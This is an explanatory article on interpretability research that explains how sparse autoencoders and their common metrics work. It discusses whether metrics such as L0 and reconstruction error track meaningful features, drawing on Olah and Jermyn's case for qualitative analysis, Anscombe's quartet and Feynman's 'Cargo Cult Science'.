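# Metrics and qualitative analysis in interpretability research: when a careful measurement misses the property it stands for

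## Background: what interpretability researchers look for and how they measure it

Interpretability research tries to find out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. It is needed because nobody writes the method a network uses, and in most cases nobody knows what that method is. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts up to billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that matters most here, looks for the method inside the network by studying which concepts the network represents, where it represents them, and how one step of the computation leads to the next.

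*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Researchers usually break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They often report how well these steps went as numbers, and there is a dispute over whether those numbers measure what people want to know.

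### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes an activation vector for every token, a list of numbers that it passes on. In some layers, each number is the strength of one neuron's response. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studies a deliberately tiny model with a single such layer of 512 neurons, so each token yields 512 numbers. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains for lay readers that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like.

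Most neurons do not stand for a single thing that researchers can identify. One neuron in the tiny model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A well-known vision model has a neuron that fires both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them.

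Most researchers think the right unit is the feature rather than the neuron. A feature is a concept or pattern that they think the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed combination of many neurons, such as a lot of neuron 40, a little of neuron 3 and a negative amount of neuron 200. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum of features. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

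This picture is a hypothesis with a good deal of support and at least one clear exception. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes work that found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside a language model. A single direction cannot represent a circle, and interventions confirmed that the model used these circles for calendar arithmetic.

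The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and declined to commit firmly to any of them. Bereska and Gavves offer two: features are either the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, or whatever a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough of them. Both definitions are clear enough in the abstract, but neither comes with a procedure for identifying a particular network's features.

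The second definition rests on superposition, the leading explanation of why neurons are polysemantic. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, but when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. This does little harm when features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small errors. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when all five occurred all the time, but when the features became rare, it began to store extra ones with some overlap.

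A neuron can become polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. They consider a network with one on-off neuron and four features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training favors the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. After experiments along these lines, the team stopped trying to train networks with monosemantic neurons and instead extracted features from ordinary networks after training.

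### How a sparse autoencoder works

They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The dictionary is much larger than the activation vector. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

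An activation vector $x$ goes in. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The outcome $f$ is a list with one number per latent, and after training nearly all of these numbers are zero. The decoder then multiplies the direction $d_i$ of each latent by that latent's value and adds everything up:

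$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

If three latents are active on a token, with values 5, 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is five times the first latent's direction, plus twice the second's, plus half the third's, plus a constant offset.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

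The first term is the squared error between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks; in the example it comes to $7.5\lambda$. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a large $\lambda$ pushes more latents to zero but loses information, while a small one gives an accurate reconstruction spread over so many latents that it is hard to read. Designers also fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions to match, with no gain in sparsity.

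Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes anything below it, and replaces the sum in the penalty with a count of the active latents.

The loss has no term for meaning, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a latent stands for, by looking at the text on which it is active and at what happens when they change its value. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined seemed to mark Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. But the match was imperfect, because on five examples of the common prefix "al-" the latent was inactive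 and a different latent specific to Arabic script was active instead.

Cases like this are the reason to distinguish latents from features. A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, which anyone can inspect. A feature belongs to the network under study, and a latent may match one feature, part of one, several or none. Much of the earlier literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) adopted "latent" in *Gemma Scope* to remove the ambiguity. They released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. No team can study that many one at a time, so researchers use summary statistics, which are single numbers computed from many observations.

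Three of these metrics are very common. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Loss recovered is the share of the network's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

The last of these needs a formula. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of SAE tests, give it as

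$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where each $H$ is the language model's loss at predicting the next token: $H_{\text{orig}}$ with the model untouched, $H^*$ with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ with the activations set to zero. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the SAE recovers 95%.

Even a simple metric can depend on a choice of formula. The Gemma Scope team compares an SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, gives a formula for explained variance that instead divides by the squared length of the activation vector, without subtracting an average. The two methods give different values for the same SAE whenever the average activation is not zero.

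### Circuits

Features are at most an inventory of what a network represents. To explain how it does something, researchers look for circuits. Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as a sub-graph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. In practice the parts are often coarser, such as attention heads, which move information from one token to another. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another well-known GPT-2 circuit determines which of two numbers is greater.

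A proposed circuit is a claim that certain parts of a network carry out a behavior and the rest contributes little. Faithfulness is how closely such an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually measure it by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behavior remains.

### Measuring without an answer key

Most machine learning systems can be tested against known answers. An engineer can test an image classifier, for example, by showing it labeled pictures and counting its mistakes. Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to test against. If an SAE produces 4,096 latents, they cannot mark each one right or wrong, and they do not know how many features the model has.

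Bricken and colleagues looked early on for one easily measured quantity that could serve as test loss does, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Instead, they read through latents by hand, checked how many were in use and how often each fired, tracked reconstruction error, and practiced on toy models in which they had planted the features themselves. Little had changed two years later. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable metric for SAE quality, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) repeated the statement almost word for word in *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release.

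Researchers can partly fill this gap by specifying some ground-truth concepts themselves. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. It then estimates how likely a latent is to be more active on a sentence that contains the concept than on one that does not. This tests latents against known answers, but the researchers chose the concepts, and the network may represent sentences using different ones.

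Results tables tend to blur the distinction between the property of interest, the proxy metric and the measurement. The property of interest is what the researcher wants to know about the network, such as whether a latent corresponds to one concept that the network uses. A proxy metric is a number that researchers compute because they believe it rises and falls with that property. Explained variance at a given L0 is a common example. The measurement is the act of computing the number on particular data. McDougall and colleagues, for example, computed theirs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, excluding special tokens such as padding.

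Measuring a poor proxy more carefully does not make it a better proxy. If a team evaluated its SAE on ten times as much text, it would know the explained variance more precisely, but it would learn nothing more about whether explained variance correlates with having latents that match concepts.

Psychologists and statisticians call a metric reliable if it gives the same result when someone measures the same thing again, and valid if it tracks the property its users claim it measures. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. A person who weighs 70 kilograms can step on it five times and see 72 every time.

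A scale that is always off by the same amount still ranks people correctly by weight and shows how much a dieter has lost, so a measurement's validity depends on how people use it. If the scale responded to height instead, its readings would be just as repeatable, but they wouldn't change as a dieter lost weight. Across a crowd, they would still correlate with weight, since taller people tend to be heavier.

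Of the two, reliability is much easier to check. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran several SAE metrics five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written explanation of that latent, averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Another metric, which tests whether switching off a few latents damages one concept without damaging neighboring ones, varied by 23% of its average at one setting.

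Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could pass this test if it were repeatable. To check validity, Chanin built SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known in advance, and compared the scores with the right answers. Chanin could not check the automated interpretability score this way, because the artificial features had no verbal meaning for a language model to explain.

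## The argument against metric-first interpretability research

Researchers can fill a paper with precise, repeatable measurements of a metric that nobody has validated. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay from March 2024, object to this habit. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, both of Anthropic, see it in some interpretability papers and in neighboring machine learning work: someone defines a metric, claims that it corresponds to a property of interest, and then measures it very rigorously. Their argument has four steps:

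1. A summary statistic boils a large body of data down to one number, so it hides most of what is in the data.
2. Mature sciences can rely on such numbers because people there know what the numbers mean and have only a few hypotheses to tell apart.
3. Interpretability has neither advantage.
4. The weak point of a metric-based paper is therefore the link between the metric and the property, and error bars do nothing to strengthen that link.

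They conclude that interpretability researchers should treat qualitative results as first-class findings and keep returning to them, to avoid getting lost or fooling themselves. They name only one case, from Anthropic's own work. Summary statistics made a training change called tanh regularization look promising until the team inspected the features by hand. They don't say how many papers fit the pattern, so their case rests mostly on their reasoning.

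### Anscombe's quartet

Olah and Jermyn illustrate the loss of information with four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, Anscombe complained that few statisticians escape the notion that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough".

Each dataset has eleven points. In all four, x averages 9 with a variance of 11, and y averages 7.50 with a variance of about 4.12. The correlation between x and y is about 0.816, and the best-fitting straight line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$, which accounts for 67% of the variance in y. The first three datasets share their x values:

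| x | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y in dataset I | 4.26 | 5.68 | 7.24 | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.81 | 8.04 | 8.33 | 10.84 | 7.58 | 9.96 |
| y in dataset II | 3.10 | 4.74 | 6.13 | 7.26 | 8.14 | 8.77 | 9.14 | 9.26 | 9.13 | 8.74 | 8.10 |
| y in dataset III | 5.39 | 5.73 | 6.08 | 6.42 | 6.77 | 7.11 | 7.46 | 7.81 | 8.15 | 12.74 | 8.84 |

Dataset I is what most people imagine when they read the statistics, a loose cloud of points rising from left to right. Dataset II is a smooth arch that peaks at x = 11, with each step to the right adding about 0.25 less to y than the step before. In dataset III, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35, and the eleventh, at x = 13, sits more than four units above it. That point raises the fitted slope to 0.5 and lowers the correlation from almost 1 to 0.816.

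Dataset IV has ten points at x = 8, with y ranging from 5.25 to 8.84, and one point at x = 19 with y = 12.50. Without that last point, x would not vary and the slope would be undefined.

At x = 20, the fitted line predicts y = 13 for every dataset. That is a reasonable guess for dataset I. If the patterns in the other datasets continued, y would be about −1 on the arch in dataset II and about 11 on the line through the ten points of dataset III other than the outlier. Nobody could say what y would be for dataset IV.

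You can't see this from the error bars. In all four datasets, the slope has a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.77, and the P value is also the same, as the statistics software company GraphPad points out.

Averages in interpretability can hide just as much. One SAE might use 50 latents on every token, while another uses 10 on 90% of tokens and 410 on the rest. Both have an average L0 of 50.

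The quartet is weaker evidence against numbers in general. GraphPad also lists statistics that differ between the datasets, such as a runs test, which checks whether neighboring points tend to fall on the same side of the line. In the arch, two points lie below the line, the next seven above it and the last two below it. Researchers can therefore detect the curve with a number, but they have to suspect it first, and the easiest way to do that is to plot the data.

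Reading examples also leaves out most of the data. One graph can show all of a dataset with eleven points, but someone who reads the twenty texts that activate a latent most strongly has skipped all the others, including those that activate it weakly. However, a reader can notice something they were not looking for, while a metric responds only to what its designer built into it.

### Too many possible explanations

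Surprises like that matter most when nobody has a good list of possible explanations. Olah and Jermyn contrast this with a gravitational-wave experiment. Physicists who want to test general relativity against Chern-Simons gravity, a rival theory, can identify a quantity for which the two theories predict different values and then measure it. One number is enough because they have good reason to think that one of their few candidate theories is right.

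A physicist in the 1800s who asked where the Sun gets its energy had no such list, since nobody knew about nuclear reactions. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose that this physicist considers two explanations, burning fuel and slow contraction under gravity, and thinks them equally likely. Some measurement then gives a result that had a chance of 1 in 100,000 if the Sun burns fuel and 1 in 1,000 if it contracts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

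$$P(\text{contraction} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.00001} \approx 0.99$$

The physicist is now 99% sure of a false explanation. Both explanations fit the data terribly, but the formula only compares explanations on the list, and more precision would not add nuclear fusion to that list.

Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in a similar position, because even the idea that a network's activity breaks down into features is open to debate. For example, researchers found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Two teams that compare their SAEs by explained variance are comparing two ways of splitting activations into single directions, and the better score gives neither team a reason to consider circles.

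History offers some support for starting with observation. Olah and Jermyn write that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and that it led to quantitative tools, such as counting white blood cells in cancer research, only decades later. Most scientists train in mature fields, so they may bring habits suited to quantitative work. But the examples are famous successes chosen in hindsight, so they can't show how often early observers were wrong.

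Sharkey (2025) disputes that the field is this unformed. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn considered a field pre-paradigmatic when its members had not yet settled on shared concepts, methods and standards. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm all along, and that it took nearly all its ideas from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units.

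Neuroscientists were already looking in 1959 for the stimulus that most excites a neuron, and they have long disabled parts of brains to see what changes. They also developed the sparse coding that SAEs build on. They were describing neurons with mixed responses from perhaps 1998, well before polysemantic neurons caused what Sharkey calls the crisis of the first wave of interpretability.

If this is right, researchers have fewer hypotheses to sort through than Olah and Jermyn suggest, and they could have found some of them sooner by reading neuroscience papers. But people can share a paradigm without having trustworthy metrics. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also describes the current approach as in crisis, and its list of unsolved problems begins with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. A metric for feature quality is therefore questionable whether or not the field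 has a paradigm. Sharkey also grants that the field could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning, and doubts in the comments that the label makes much difference to what researchers should do.

### Feynman's cargo cults

Olah and Jermyn call the rigorous measurement of unvalidated metrics a kind of cargo-cult science. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) described Pacific islanders who had seen wartime planes land with goods and wanted them to come back. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. Everything looked right, but no planes landed. Feynman thought much research in education and psychology similarly followed the outward forms of science but lacked something essential.

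Feynman thought the missing thing was a demanding kind of honesty that requires scientists to report everything that might make their result invalid, including the other explanations they considered and how they ruled them out. He contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that a cooking oil does not soak through food. The claim is true, but no oil soaks through food at the right temperature, and every oil does at other temperatures.

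Feynman's parable fits interpretability only in part. As Olah and Jermyn say, a paper full of line plots with standard deviation bars can look rigorous without being so. But Feynman's remedy was disclosure, and a team can't disclose that its metric is invalid if it doesn't know. The mistake is also harder to notice than the one in the parable. The islanders could see that no planes were landing, but researchers with a poor metric may keep getting excellent scores until someone runs a separate test.

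Another story in the speech is more relevant. In 1937 an experimenter named Young wanted to find out whether rats could learn to enter the third door along from wherever they started in a corridor. The rats kept going to the door where the food had been the time before, although the corridor looked uniform. Young painted the doors to match, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and then covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the laboratory lights, but they could still tell the doors apart. They recognized the place by the sound of the floor. Once Young set the corridor in sand, they had to learn to go to the third door.

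Feynman called this a first-rate experiment because Young had discovered what anyone must do to learn something about rats, and he complained that later researchers ignored it. The rats' choice of door was the measurement, and Young found what it responded to by removing one possible cue after another, rather than by studying a few rats closely and describing them. The story therefore supports validating measurements as much as it supports qualitative research.

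Feynman's speech also complicates the contrast with mature sciences. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later published values rose only gradually. According to Feynman, physicists searched for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close. They knew exactly what the charge of an electron meant and still misled one another for a while. Their advantage was that others could measure the same quantity again and eventually settle on the higher value.

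### Why summary statistics are popular

Olah and Jermyn offer two explanations for why researchers like summary statistics so much. One is that summary statistics suit the standard tools for presenting data. Scientists in nearly every field can read a line plot, but each point on it has to be a single number. Richer data needs custom displays, often interactive ones, which someone has to build. Olah and Jermyn compare this to early chemistry, when many scientists made their own glassware.

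The other explanation is that summary statistics are easy to defend. Even in the worst case, scientists who present their results in a standard format are still recognizably doing science. A team that shows forty annotated latents must first persuade readers that these count as evidence. This convention makes sense in a mature field, where people have settled on good statistics and know their pitfalls, but in a young field it can reward researchers for reporting a number that nobody understands.

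Both explanations are plausible, but Olah and Jermyn give no evidence for them, and there are better reasons to use metrics. A team that shows examples can choose its most attractive latents, but it can't do this with a score computed the same way for every latent. In a collection as large as Gemma Scope, people also need an automatic measure just to decide which latents to look at.

Olah and Jermyn admit that qualitative researchers can very easily fool themselves. Their main safeguard is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. Some critics take the opposite view from Olah and Jermyn and argue that trust in intuition led the field astray.

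### Looking first or validating first

Olah and Jermyn want researchers to do quantitative work where it is appropriate. They say that quantitative and qualitative work often help each other and that the line between them can be blurry. It is blurry in one of their own examples, superconductivity, which they count among the great qualitative discoveries even though physicists observed a number, electrical resistance, dropping to zero.

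Critics of metric-first research argue that a precise measurement can't be assumed to teach us about a property unless someone has shown that the metric tracks it. They also object to the idea that a finding has to be a number to count. They suspect that in a young field, good metrics grow out of qualitative work and deserve skepticism at first.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind distinguishes between reproducing a result, which means getting statistically similar values on a rerun, and reproducing an inference, which means reaching similar conclusions from different experimental setups. Error bars over random seeds help only with reproducing results. A field also needs what Nguyen calls conceptual rigor, because its concepts determine what counts as evidence. Researchers using different setups can reach the same wrong conclusion about "interpretable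 features" if they share a mistaken idea of what a feature is.

Olah and Jermyn respond to all this by looking harder at individual cases. But researchers who accept their premises could instead validate metrics before relying on them. *InterpBench* (2024), which presents a collection of networks for testing circuit-finding methods, starts from almost the same complaint. Nobody knows the true circuits of the models that people care about, so nobody can check whether a test of proposed circuits distinguishes true ones from false ones. *InterpBench* treats qualitative evidence as laborious to gather and possibly unreliable, so instead of collecting more, it trains networks to contain a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary networks. Chanin, who advises against using two of SAEBench's metrics after testing them, takes the same approach to SAEs.

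Immaturity alone does not seem to rule out relying on metrics or mean that a field must begin with qualitative work. Nguyen describes how the rest of deep learning advanced rapidly through experiments and benchmark scores, even though researchers disagreed about what intelligence and understanding are and could seldom predict their results.

Zach Furman suggested an explanation in a 2025 post on LessWrong. Mainstream machine learning has public benchmarks that check researchers' work against correct answers. On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, a bad idea for an image classifier produces a bad score. Researchers can therefore work fast, with weak statistics, and still produce something useful. Interpretability has no such set of correct answers, so researchers who bring those habits to it lack the check that made the habits safe.

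Furman gave saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network, as an example of a method that became popular through hype and then stalled. Furman also named SAEs, but conceded that this was perhaps a bit harsh and that they might still hold promise.

Furman wanted researchers to design their own safeguards by asking, before publishing, where they could be fooling themselves and what concrete test would reveal it. As a warning, Furman cited a well-known study that applied neuroscientists' standard methods to a simple computer chip and got plausible explanations that entirely missed how the chip works. If Sharkey is right that interpretability got its methods from neuroscience, the field has reason to worry about this result.

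One of the people behind InterpBench asked in reply why the field should not require tests on systems with a known answer, as that study had recommended. This was not a call to import the standards of ordinary benchmarks. Furman agreed that such tests were a good research direction, but pointed out that researchers who train a network in a realistic way can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, while if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the result may not be realistic. Furman therefore did not think people could pursue higher scores on InterpBench as freely as they do on an ordinary benchmark. Another commenter thought the whole enterprise was misguided, since anyone who wants to predict what a network will do can simply run it.

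The lack of correct answers thus explains more than the field's youth does, and it makes validation the most direct remedy for a metric already in use. But validation depends on the concepts researchers bring to it, because they must decide what to plant in a test network. If they plant only features that are single directions, they will approve metrics that work well for single directions but may fail on a model that represents the days of the week as a circle.

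## Reconstruction error and sparsity as stand-ins for good features

Most papers that propose a new SAE design compare it with older ones on reconstruction error and L0. Neither number means much alone, because an SAE that can use as many latents as it likes may reproduce every activation vector almost perfectly, while one whose latents never fire is as sparse as possible and reproduces nothing. Researchers therefore train each design several times with different amounts of sparsity pressure and plot error against L0, which gives a curve for each design. If one design's curve lies below another's, it has less error at every level of sparsity, and researchers usually consider it the better design.

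*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used curves of reconstruction error against L0 to argue for the TopK SAE. With 32,768 latents, the TopK SAE had less error than the standard ReLU design at the same L0.

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a dictionary of the true features will reconstruct them well with few latents active. Comparing dictionaries by reconstruction and sparsity relies on the converse, that a dictionary which reconstructs well with few latents probably consists of the true features, and this doesn't follow. Gao and colleagues give an extreme counterexample in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector, so it would reconstruct perfectly with one latent active at a time but would just be a lookup table.

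"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" states that a better curve of reconstruction error against sparsity is not the end goal, and it tests its SAEs in other ways too. It also cautions against relying on loss recovered, which compares the model's loss with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in to its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. The paper's largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

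### Colors and shapes

Even a finite dictionary can score better than the correct one. Suppose a network represents colored shapes, each either red or blue and either a square or a circle. The directions for red, blue, square and circle are orthogonal unit vectors $r$, $b$, $s$ and $c$, and the activation vector for a blue square is $b + s$. Suppose also that later layers use color and shape separately, so these four directions are the features an SAE ought to find.

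One possible SAE has a latent for each feature. On a blue square, its "blue" and "square" latents both have the value 1. Another has a latent for each combination of features. Because every direction in the dictionary must have length one, its "blue square" latent points along $(b + s)/\sqrt{2}$ and must have the value $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to reproduce the input.

| Dictionary | Latents | Reconstruction error | L0 | L1 cost |
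|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true features | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Four combinations | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The wrong dictionary scores better on the plot. It also has a lower training loss for any positive $\lambda$, so training pushes the SAE towards it. Replacing the L1 penalty with a count of active latents would make the problem worse, because the wrong dictionary's penalty would then be half of the right one's instead of 71%.

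A larger dictionary has more room for latents that represent combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an example with three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent each color and shape separately but not all nine combinations, which would take nine latents.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy experiment inspired by Olah's earlier writing about shapes and colors as features that occur in combination. The toy network had two pairs of features, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The SAEs overwhelmingly learned the combinations instead of the individual features. When 75% of inputs contained only a single feature, more SAEs found the individual features, but no choice of training settings made this reliable.

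Commenters objected to calling the combinations wrong. No feature in the original data appeared without a partner, so the pairs were arguably the more natural description. The post's main author agreed that, at least in the first dataset, the intended features were not the true ones.

This is a problem for anyone who judges an SAE by its fit to activations. Another LessWrong post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argues that an SAE trained on a single layer can't show whether the network uses separate features for "blue" and "square" or a single "blue square" feature. That depends on what later layers do. If a later neuron responds to blue things of every shape, the network uses color as a feature, but the SAE's L0 is the same whether or not such a neuron exists.

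The post also points out that sparsity doesn't always favor combinations. If three colors and three shapes were all present at once, a latent for every pair would mean nine active latents instead of six. One commenter thought the distinction hardly mattered, because anyone who knows how a network treats red squares and red circles can work out how it treats red things. This seems fair if the aim is to list the concepts a network represents. But the distinction still matters when comparing two SAEs by L0, since one may score better only because it describes the same information in larger units.

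Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real SAEs. They took SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these latents added information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others largely repeated information it already contained, so the team used them to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. On average, these replacements lowered both L0 and the error. Part of the larger SAEs' advantage on the curve therefore came from describing similar information with fewer active latents.

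The team also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that seemed to stand for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, as one would expect if the latent were a combination. But the second SAE was also trained to find sparse descriptions, so its parts may not be the network's features either.

### When the right dictionary has more error

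In the example with colors and shapes, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and only sparsity favors the wrong one. Reconstruction error can favor the wrong dictionary too. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length one, an SAE can use only one latent per input, and 80% of the inputs containing A also contain B. On the inputs containing A, a latent along A misses B whenever B is present, for an average squared error of 0.8. A latent halfway between A and B reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when A appears alone, so its average is 0.1.

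Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 artificial features in 100 dimensions, of which 11 were present on average. Some features tended to occur together and others tended not to. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. They then built an SAE directly from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. At this L0, a training method that recovered the true features perfectly would therefore score worse on reconstruction than one that mixed them.

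Even an L0 limit that is only slightly too low can cause this problem. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Features that rarely occur together also got mixed, with a negative sign. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

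All of this applies when L0 is set below the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least. This method found the right value in their toy models, and in Gemma 2 2B it gave roughly the L0 at which small sets of latents were best at identifying known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If they are right, many published comparisons were made at L0 values where the correct dictionary would score badly.

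### The tanh penalty

Researchers at Anthropic found that these metrics conflicted with what they saw in the latents while trying to fix another problem. Olah and Jermyn later used this conflict as their example of misleading summary statistics. The original account is a short note, with Jermyn as first author, in the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research reports.

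The problem was shrinkage. The L1 penalty is supposed to turn unneeded latents off, but it also lowers the values of latents that should be on. Suppose that a single latent should have the value $a$, and that its direction overlaps with no others. Training picks the value $f$ that minimizes

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the latent gets the value 4.5. The reconstruction is too weak even if the direction is exactly right. The team suspected that this was part of the reason why its SAEs recovered less of the model's performance than it had hoped.

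It therefore replaced the L1 penalty on each latent's value $x$ with

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that the researchers choose. For small values, this is close to $Ax$, which is the same as an L1 penalty. For large values it levels off at $A/B$. If both constants are 1, the slope is 0.99 at a value of 0.1 but only 0.01 at a value of 3. A latent that is barely active still gets pushed towards zero, while a strongly active one has almost no incentive to shrink.

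The new SAEs had a better combination of the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered, than the old ones, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers eventually traced this to the new SAEs having many more latents that were active very often, some on over 10% of inputs.

L0 can't reveal such a change because it is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. A hundred latents that are each active on 20% of tokens add 20 to L0, and so do 20,000 latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens.

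The team tried a wide range of values for both constants and several small changes to the SAE's architecture, but none of them fixed the problem. The team also had no good explanation for it. One idea was that the L1 penalty works partly because it keeps pushing down on strongly active latents. The simplest version of this idea implied that a large enough tanh penalty would remove the very frequent latents, but it did not, so the team put the idea aside.

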